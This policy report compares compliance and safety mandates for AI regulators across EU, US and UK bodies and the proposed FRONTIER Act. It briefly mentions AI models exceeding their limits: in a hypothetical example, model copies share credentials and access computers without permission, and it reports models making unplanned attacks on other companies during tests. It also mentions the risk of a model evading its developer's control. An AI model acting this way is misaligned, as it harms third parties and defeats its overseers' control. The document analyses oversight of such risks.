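# Narrow and broad mandates for AI regulators

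## What is the difference between a compliance mandate and a safety mandate?

A regulator's mandate is the responsibility that legislators give it. Under a compliance mandate, the regulator has a duty to check whether companies have followed stated rules or their own published commitments. Under a safety mandate, it has a duty to prevent harm, even where nobody has broken a specific rule.

Compliance and safety mandates overlap a good deal, since people usually write rules to prevent harm. They differ when a company follows every rule and is still dangerous. This is a current concern with AI, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because lawmakers have tended to let companies write their own safety procedures. The relevant laws mostly cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually define these developers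 by computing power and revenue. A frontier AI framework is a frontier developer's written procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. In the US bills, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind.

Current US proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, have to settle what an overseer should do with developers' frameworks. In a compliance audit, the overseer checks whether the developer kept the commitments in its framework. In an adequacy assessment, the overseer judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk. Government staff can do either job, or the government can license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess a developer's safeguards.

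### Mandate, powers and discretion

A regulator's powers are what the law allows it to do in pursuit of its mandate, such as demanding documents, fining a company or revoking a licence. Another example is an emergency order, which suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent danger. Legislators choose the mandate and the powers separately, and the two don't always match.

Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor who has trained regulators for decades, gives an example of a broad duty with limited powers in *The Character of Harms*. In the early 1990s, US emergency departments treated about 25,000 baby-walker injuries a year. The Consumer Product Safety Commission wanted to stop infants falling down stairs in walkers, but accepted that it could not justify a complete ban. It worked instead on a revised voluntary standard, under which manufacturers redesigned walkers to resist tipping when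 a wheel went over the edge of a step. By 2005 annual injuries had dropped by almost 90%, to 2,600. This before-and-after count doesn't show how much of the drop the standard caused, but the case shows that a regulator can work to reduce a harm even when it can't justify banning the product involved.

A law could let an AI regulator shut down any model whose developer files paperwork late, but give the regulator no responsibility for a dangerous model whose paperwork is in order.

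Regulators also differ in how they use their powers. *Managing Discretion* (Black, 2001) defines discretion as the freedom to choose between courses of action. It describes a 1987 study in which John Braithwaite and two colleagues sorted 101 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, the "benign big guns", could revoke licences or close businesses but very rarely did. Most of the agencies were "token enforcers", whose inspectors made perfunctory checks against the rulebook and occasionally imposed perfunctory penalties.

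Under a compliance mandate, officials compare conduct with a text, but Black argues that they still exercise discretion. However precise the wording, somebody has to interpret the rule, decide which facts matter and choose what to do about a breach. In *The Regulatory Craft*, whose introduction Brookings (2016) put online, Sparrow writes that legislators sometimes grant discretion on purpose, but that it more often results from ambiguous or conflicting mandates, from conditions that legislators did not foresee, or from agencies having too few resources to do everything. A narrow mandate therefore reduces the number of judgements a regulator has to defend, but doesn't eliminate them.

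### Four things that "narrow" and "broad" can mean

People who argue about narrow and broad mandates are often arguing about different things. At least four are worth keeping apart.

- Which harms does the mandate cover? A body might deal only with catastrophic risk as the US bills define it, or with fraud, discrimination and privacy as well.
- Which companies does it cover? A mandate limited to frontier developers leaves out the businesses that adapt and use their models. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but may be ignorant of the limitations. Nobody in the chain sees the whole system.
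- What does the body judge? It may ask whether conduct conforms to a text, or whether the safeguards are adequate against the risk.
- When may it act? It might be able to act before a model's release, after release, or only once harm has occurred.

What a body covers, what it judges and when it acts vary independently. A court hearing negligence cases covers almost any harm by almost any company and asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, which is a question about adequacy, but it generally acts only after someone has suffered harm. An aircraft certifier covers one industry and one kind of danger, and acts before the product carries passengers. It isn't useful to ask which of them is broader. Compliance and safety mandates differ mainly in what the body judges, but timing also matters a great deal, because it is hard to fulfill a duty to prevent harm if the body must wait for the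 harm to happen.

Licensing is the usual way to act early. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) raised the standard objection that licences protect companies that already hold them by adding costs for newcomers.

Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact stops being able to manage risk once AI systems act without human approval. Existing regulation assumes that a company can predict and control the risks of its activity, and both assumptions are weaker when an AI agent chooses its own means to a goal. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is mostly about businesses that use AI in fields such as financial services, but it seems reasonable to extend the argument to frontier developers, who also run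 agents whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

### Prescriptive rules, goal-setting rules and what they cost

Whatever the regulator's mandate, someone has to decide what kind of rules companies face. A prescriptive rule states exactly what a company must do, such as run a specified set of 500 test questions on every model before release. A goal-setting rule states the required result, such as that the model gives a novice no meaningful help in producing a pathogen, and leaves the method to the company.

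Coglianese's *Rule Design* sorts rules by whether they address means or ends and by whether they are "micro" or "macro", which is roughly whether they deal with one contributor to a problem or with the whole problem. These distinctions help to place the frontier AI framework, which fits neither of the simple types. A law that requires a developer to write a framework and follow it dictates a means, planning, but leaves the content of the plan to the developer. An auditor who checks compliance is therefore comparing the developer's conduct with a text the developer wrote, and a vague or modest framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one.

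How much judgment a compliance mandate requires depends on the type of rule the regulator enforces. Checking compliance is close to clerical if the law requires specific tests. But if the law requires keeping risk low, the regulator can't check compliance without judging whether the safeguards are adequate, so a compliance mandate becomes close to an adequacy assessment.

Economists have analysed a related choice, between rules and standards. Kaplow (1997, *General Characteristics of Rules*) distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Legislators who write a rule supply the content before anyone acts, for example by listing the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. With a standard, they prohibit releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide afterwards whether a given substance was hazardous. Kaplow credits several of his points about costs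 and behaviour to earlier work, including Ehrlich and Posner (1974, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*).

The argument about cost runs as follows. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, rules typically cost more to create, because somebody must do the research and settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every company deciding how to act, and every official judging a past act, has to work out what the standard requires. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing the rule, let *s* be the saving each time someone interprets or applies it, and let *n* be the number of times this happens. On cost alone, the rule is the better choice when

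*n* × *s* > *W*

If a rule costs $3 million more to write than a standard and saves $10,000 per use (both figures are invented), it recovers the extra cost after 300 uses. A speed limit would reach 300 uses in minutes. A rule about testing frontier models, which a handful of companies release a few times a year, might take years, and the test could be obsolete by then. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and well understood, while standards tend to suit conduct that is rare or changes fast.

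Besides cost, Kaplow considers behaviour. He argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply, in advance, what it requires. A company facing an open-ended standard has to guess what the standard requires, and may overestimate or underestimate it.

Two of Kaplow's qualifications matter for AI regulators. First, a law's wording is a poor guide to how it works. If everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study of dangerous substances, a vague prohibition works almost like a list. By the same logic, a regulator with a broad safety duty can give companies much of the certainty of a rule by publishing how it intends to judge them. Second, open-ended standards do not automatically produce finer judgements. Many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if asked what a safe operation looks like. A safety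 regulator with few staff could easily make cruder judgements than it would by applying a good rulebook.

### Sparrow's distinction

While the economic account concerns the commands that companies face, Sparrow's work concerns how regulators see their own job. Sparrow (2012) contrasts a "legal model", focused on compliance, with an "expert model", focused on risks. Thentia's *What is risk-based regulation?* summarises his teaching as saying that regulators following the legal model put their resources into harms that break the rules, while those following the expert model also address harms that don't.

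*The Character of Harms* describes a harm of this sort. After bushfires in Canberra in 2003, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission noticed that many homeowners had insured their houses for much less than the cost of rebuilding them. Buying too little insurance is not illegal, so an official looking only for violations would have had little reason to take this up. The commission launched a project on underinsurance anyway.

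Sparrow's slogan for this approach is to pick important problems and fix them. He finds it odd that agencies win innovation awards for doing so, since most of them exist to control harm. He thinks this happens because agencies organise themselves around programmes and processes (inspections, permits, complaints), and real hazards often fit none of them. In *How regulators can benefit from a focus on risk* (2019), an interview published by ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, he calls the processes inescapable and says that risk work should complement them.

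Sparrow's cases are mostly successes that he selected, with no matched agencies that stuck to compliance for comparison, so they show that harm reduction is possible but not how often it works. The term "risk-based" regulation can also mislead, because people use it to mean several different things, which Sparrow (2020) lists in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*. Some companies hope it means that officials will bother them less about minor breaches, and some regulators take it to mean trusting industry to regulate itself, but neither of these is a safety mandate.

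### A worked example: the omitted hazard

Imagine a developer whose published framework commits it to two sets of tests before each release, one for help with biological weapons and one for skill at cyberattacks. It runs both on a new model, the model stays under the thresholds, and the company publishes the results on time. Some of its engineers have noticed that when many copies of the model work together, the copies share login credentials and access computers without permission. The framework covers only single copies. One engineer writes a memo about the problem, and the company releases the model.

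A compliance auditor must ask for evidence that the developer kept each commitment. The developer kept them all, so the auditor must report that it complied, even after reading the memo. The auditor might still mention the problem, and Black notes that enforcement officials often consider a rule's purpose as well as its letter, but the mandate does not require this. If the developer had also promised in the framework to update it whenever staff discover a new risk, the omission would itself be a breach, and the auditor would have to report it.

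An adequacy assessor has to determine whether the framework and safeguards control the risk, so it must look for what is missing, including by asking how the company chose its two hazards and talking to the engineers. An assessor who learns of the credential-sharing must weigh it and, if it is serious, report that the framework is inadequate, but has no obligation beyond that. An assessor from an IVO can withhold its approval but cannot order the developer to do anything unless the law adds that power. The assessor may also miss the problem if the engineers notice it the week after the assessment, or have to set it aside if the law limits the assessment to listed hazards that don't include it.

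A body with a safety duty must deal with the hazard itself, if its mandate covers that kind of harm. It has to find out how serious the behaviour is and get the developer to reduce the danger, by order if it has that power and otherwise by persuasion or a public warning. It should also check whether other developers' models behave the same way, since its duty concerns the harm rather than one company's compliance. The baby-walker case suggests that it need not ban the model. But if it knew or should have known of the hazard and did nothing, it has failed at its job even though the developer broke no rule.

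A legislature could also put the burden of proof on the company by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody would still have to judge whether the argument is sound.

### The case for each mandate

The case for a compliance mandate is mostly that it is fair to companies and restrains regulators. Regulators can fine companies or close them, so companies should be able to find out in advance what would lead to either penalty. Sparrow himself reports that regulators everywhere struggle to reconcile harm reduction with fairness, consistency, proportionality and predictability. Written rules also let courts and the public check the regulator's decisions, which makes it harder for officials to favour one company or act on a private theory of what is dangerous. And checking whether a company has followed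 clear rules takes less expertise than judging whether an unfamiliar technology is safe.

The argument for a safety mandate is that written rules cover only the hazards people foresaw when writing them. If new hazards appear faster than legislators or companies revise the text, a regulator confined to it will keep certifying companies that are dangerous in ways the text doesn't cover. A duty to prevent harm also gives officials a reason to look for new hazards. The drawback is that outsiders must assess the regulator's judgement, which is harder than checking whether it followed the rules. Sparrow told ANZSOG that he nevertheless thinks this is the more appropriate form of accountability.

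Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public, is a risk under both mandates. Companies can lobby over the text of the rules or over the regulator's judgement. The mandates differ more clearly in who is responsible for gaps in regulation. MDRAN's *Regulatory Faultlines* (2025), an Australian policy brief, argues that critics focus too much on regulators when government and parliament are responsible for designing the system. On that view, legislators who choose a compliance mandate remain responsible for noticing when the rules are out of date. If they choose a safety mandate, they hand much of that job to the regulator and should give it the staff and powers to do it.

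## What are today's AI oversight bodies required to do?

As of December 2026, AI oversight bodies with legal powers mostly have compliance mandates. The clearest exception is in the European Union, where national authorities must act against a high-risk AI system that is dangerous even though it meets every legal requirement. Several well-known bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, have no power over companies and depend on their cooperation. In the US, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies relies on auditors that the companies hire.

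| Body | Harms covered | Companies covered | What it judges | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Systemic risks, plus copyright and transparency failures | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Compliance, and whether the most advanced models pose a serious risk | Receives notice during training, but doesn't approve releases |
| EU national market surveillance authorities | Risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and other public interests | Mainly providers and users of high-risk systems | Compliance, then whether a compliant system is still dangerous | Mostly after a system reaches the market |
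| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General (SB 53) | Mainly catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Whether the developer published and followed a framework and reported honestly | After an incident or breach |
| New York's new office and Attorney General (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Mainly catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | After an incident or breach |
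| UK AI Security Institute | Serious risks from advanced AI | Developers that cooperate | What models can do and how well safeguards hold | Tests before or after release, but can't give orders |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mainly national security risks | Developers that cooperate | Models' capabilities and security | Tests before or after release, but can't give orders |
| Super Intelligence Force | None specified | None specified | Nothing; it coordinates federal policy | No known power over companies |
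| Auditors under the White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computers | The six signatories | Whether controls operate as intended | During training and deployment, by agreement with the company |

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Act's stated purposes include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, a better internal market and support for innovation, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. A purpose clause guides how officials and courts read the rest of a law, but it doesn't oblige any particular regulator to prevent harm. Any such duty would be in the enforcement articles, which treat general-purpose models and systems differently. A general-purpose model is the underlying technology, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and a system is a product built with AI, often on top of such a model.

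According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU AI Act has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervise general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of ordinary products, generally supervise high-risk systems. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises the system instead. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

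If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. If a German company built the tool on OpenAI's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a German authority would supervise the tool.

Articles 88 to 94 contain the procedure for models:

- Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models. It delegates the work to the AI Office.
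- Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply, including whether they keep to codes of practice. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about its provider.
- Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office an alert about a model that it suspects of posing a risk across the EU.
- Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information.
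- Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can do this because the documents were not enough to settle whether the provider complied, or in order to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 94 gives providers procedural rights.

Article 91 lets the European Commission request information mainly to check compliance. The Commission's *Article 91* page refers to information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", although the scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own tasks. Articles 92 and 93 are broader because they let officials investigate a systemic risk, and ask the provider to reduce it, without first finding that the provider broke a rule.

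Gardhouse and colleagues write that the EU AI Act explicitly tasks the competent authority with responding to serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Commission can choose whether to intervene when a serious incident involves a general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore has some of the powers a safety regulator would want, but its mandate is closer to a compliance mandate.

Besides filing paperwork, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risk is a goal-setting rule, so checking compliance with it means judging whether a provider's measures are adequate.

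The Code of Practice of July 2025 is the main guide to what counts as adequate. It is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they meet their obligations. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and model providers played a leading role. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that signing the Code doesn't exempt a company from the law. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but notably not Meta. They also find the Code quite permissive. Providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and have to justify their choice. The AI Office could interpret those phrases strictly or leniently, and its interpretation will probably matter more than anything in Articles 88 to 94.

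Other parts of the Act limit the AI Office's mandate in two ways. First, the heavier duties concern systemic risks, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model that discriminates against job applicants may not count. Second, providers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, though the Office learns a good deal early on. Providers must notify it when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, and signatories to the Code must also send it their safety framework and then a report on each model around the time of release.

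### The information requests of August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Providers' obligations had started a year earlier. In between, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

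At the end of August, the Commission sent its first binding requests for information. According to Mondaq, it sent one set to developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab 48 instead reports that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, most of the companies received questions about copyright and transparency, while a smaller group had to answer questions about safety and security.

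The Commission didn't at first name the companies it had asked for information, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models made unplanned attacks on other companies during test runs. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

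A request is an early step. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and etailment reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for this purpose. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, and notes that the requests are not findings of a breach. No fine, recall or other enforcement decision appears to have followed.

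Enforcement may take some time, partly because investigations are slow and partly because companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. Officials therefore need to know a model's release date before they can tell which obligations apply to it.

### National authorities and Article 82

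Each EU country must designate at least one market surveillance authority for AI. These authorities will enforce stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include systems for sensitive uses such as education and the courts, and safety components of certain products. It isn't always clear which systems qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify almost 40%.

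*Article 79* sets out the usual procedure. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. "Risk" has the same meaning as in EU product law, roughly a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's foreseeable use. If the authority finds a breach, it requires the company to correct the problem or to withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system and tells the other EU countries, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 79*.

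An authority that could only use Article 79 could not act if the evaluation found no breach. *Article 82* covers this case. Suppose that, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a city buys a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The provider has tested it properly, built in an override button and written instructions telling dispatchers to review each ranking. On busy nights the dispatchers approve the rankings without reading them, and some seriously ill callers wait too long. Perhaps nobody has broken the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers must design systems so that people can oversee them, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige users to put the providers' oversight measures into practice.

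1. The national authority learns about the delays, perhaps from an incident report or a complaint, and evaluates the system under Article 79. It finds that the system complies.
2. The authority consults the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights in that field.
3. It decides whether the system nevertheless presents a risk to health or safety, to fundamental rights or to another public interest that the law protects. Here it finds a risk to callers' health.
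4. It must now require the provider, or another company or body responsible for the system, to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk without undue delay. It may set a deadline. The provider might change the software so that a dispatcher has to open each call before accepting its ranking.
5. The provider must make the correction in every affected system that it has supplied in the EU, including those in other cities.
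6. The country informs the Commission and the other member states of what it found and what it ordered.
7. The Commission consults the countries and companies concerned, decides whether the national measure was justified and, if necessary, proposes a different one.

Step 4 makes this a safety mandate. The text uses "shall", so an authority that has found the risk can't close the case just because the paperwork is in order. The Commission's review in step 7 gives companies some protection, since an official with an unusual view of what is dangerous must also persuade the Commission.

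The mandate is still limited to high-risk systems. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply to the developer in the earlier example whose models shared login credentials, though the AI Office could investigate that under Article 92. The mandate also applies only after an authority has had reason to suspect a problem and has carried out an evaluation, so authorities need good ways of hearing about problems.

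The delay to the high-risk rules limits Article 82 more immediately. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82* page gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, but in mid-2026 EU legislators postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An authority might try to use Article 82 at once by arguing that a system trivially complies with obligations that don't apply yet. That would be a strange way to begin, and it seems more likely that the article will do little before the end of 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, when the delay was still a proposal, that it would not directly affect the AI Office's separate powers over models in Articles 91 to 93.

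### The US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires frontier developers to disclose information to the state and the public. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

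The Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, receives these reports but doesn't enforce the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and could do so if a developer published no framework, left out a topic the law requires, ignored its own commitments or made false statements about catastrophic risk.

California does not require anyone to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. For example, the developer must describe the thresholds at which it would treat a capability as dangerous, but it chooses those thresholds itself. It complies even if they are weak, as long as it describes them accurately and sticks to them.

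New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows SB 53 closely. Its deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter, at 72 hours, and the Attorney General again brings the cases. The larger difference is that the law creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. The office will receive developers' reports, publish its own annual report and have the power to write regulations. It might eventually use that power to require more than disclosure, but it has no general duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

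Legislators in both states had earlier voted for broader bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar ban, but later amendments removed it. In practice, either ban would have required the Attorney General, and then a judge, to consider whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

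Two other California bills address outside assessment. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. These bodies would be IVOs, though the bill uses a different name. A developer with a certificate would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The private body would judge the developer's safeguards, and the Attorney General would decide whether the body's plan for judging them was acceptable. The adequacy of safeguards would therefore matter mainly for developers that wanted the legal protection.

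Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in the same year. Under the bill, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. The bill would not itself require any developer to have an audit, so its effect depends on other laws that do.

Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure on frontier developers. When a state uses outside auditors, its instructions determine whether they conduct compliance audits or adequacy assessments.

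### Institutes and task forces without regulatory power

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory mandate and can't order a company to do anything. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, tries to break their safeguards and publishes research. Developers give it access to their models by agreement.

Voluntary access has sometimes worked better than a law. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that the British institute was the only public body that had tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had caused alarm over its skill at cyberattacks. The European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access, though OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission,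 whose enforcement powers didn't begin until August. But while the institute tests whether safeguards hold, as an adequacy assessor would, it has no power to act on the results. If it found a model alarming, it could only tell the developer and ministers, and rely on them to act.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Department of Commerce. It evaluates models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It doesn't license models or block their release.

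The federal government has also tried to make testing before release more routine. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), reports that officials met four developers in August to review a voluntary framework under which companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the group as a task force that will coordinate federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer,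 and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Some members run agencies that can investigate companies, but those agencies already had that power. The announcement gave the group no duty to prevent any particular harm, and no statute appears to authorize it.

The Department of Justice has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from Clayton's. According to the National Law Review, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities for them and acts as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. It mainly deals with unlawful conduct, such as fraud and misuse by foreign states, so it would probably not look into a developer that lawfully released a dangerous model.

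### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulator. In its main clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises four layers of checks.

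- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
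- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Each company has its own board committee, which is the closest thing the accord has to an oversight body. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

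The White House announced deadlines later, after administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

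The auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The companies have also asked them to check only whether the controls operate as intended. If a company's monitoring is supposed to sample one conversation in a thousand, for example, an auditor can confirm that it does so without assessing whether that rate is enough.

The accord makes one demanding promise, that models will not enter technical systems in unintended ways. If the developer in the earlier example had signed it, the company would have been in breach when its models shared credentials, even though its framework covered only single copies. An auditor who used that promise as the standard would be assessing results, and would come close to judging adequacy. But the company hires the auditor and can agree on a narrower task, and the accord gives outsiders no way to object. The signatories acknowledge that it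 "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

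## What kind of regulator do the current US proposals create?

The main federal proposal falls between a compliance mandate and a safety mandate. Auditors would check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, and private organisations licensed by the regulator would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model in an emergency, but would not have to. Some rival proposals would have a government agency vet models before release, while the AI developer Anthropic wants the government to have to get a judge's approval before blocking a model.

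The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Congress hasn't passed it, and Trahan is rewriting parts of it. The bill would assign most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

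### Who and what the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill has three tiers of developer. Companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and have an annual compliance audit |
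| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have an IVO continually assess whether safeguards are adequate |

The Secretary could issue an emergency order against a developer in any tier.

The audits, assessments and emergency orders all concern catastrophic risk. A risk qualifies only if the possible harm is large enough and the model contributes to it in one of three ways. The model might provide help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of separate users to harm themselves would probably fall outside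 the definition, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. But he objects that a company counts as a very large developer only if it passes both a spending and a revenue threshold. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything, and wouldn't need an IVO. The large developer tier has the same flaw, so without revenue the company wouldn't need a framework or an audit either. If it never released its model, it would only have to report incidents.

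The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. This seems to conflict with the same section's instruction to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. If better algorithms let a company use half of 10^26 operations to build a model as dangerous as today's largest, the Under Secretary could conclude that the law ought to cover it, but only Congress could lower the threshold to include it. The sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller companies that officials wouldn't gradually extend the law to them. King would let the threshold move in either direction, and would prefer that a model could also qualify by scoring high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

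### The compliance audit

Section 4(c) requires each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant expertise but doesn't need a licence.

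The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good. King compares the auditor to a professor who skims an essay to check that it answers the question, without assessing the argument. As in California, a developer that sets itself weak thresholds can pass.

The Under Secretary might be able to change this. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, the office must issue minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. If the requirements capped how much help a model could give with biological weapons, for example, a developer would have to do more than keep the promises it chose to make. It isn't clear how far such rules could go. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the power to write rules "narrow". It also describes the minimum requirements as binding on frameworks, but section 4 of the bill doesn't mention them in its list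 of what a framework must contain.

### The IVO's assessment

Under section 5, a very large developer must also hire an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The assessment covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the government sees them.

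Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose models shared login credentials, was in the top tier. The compliance auditor would still find that it had followed its framework. The IVO would have to consider whether the behaviour could contribute to a catastrophe, perhaps through a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage. If it could, the IVO would report the omission as a deficiency and recommend a fix. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If the problem came to light between reports, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report within a week of concluding that its earlier approval no longer held.

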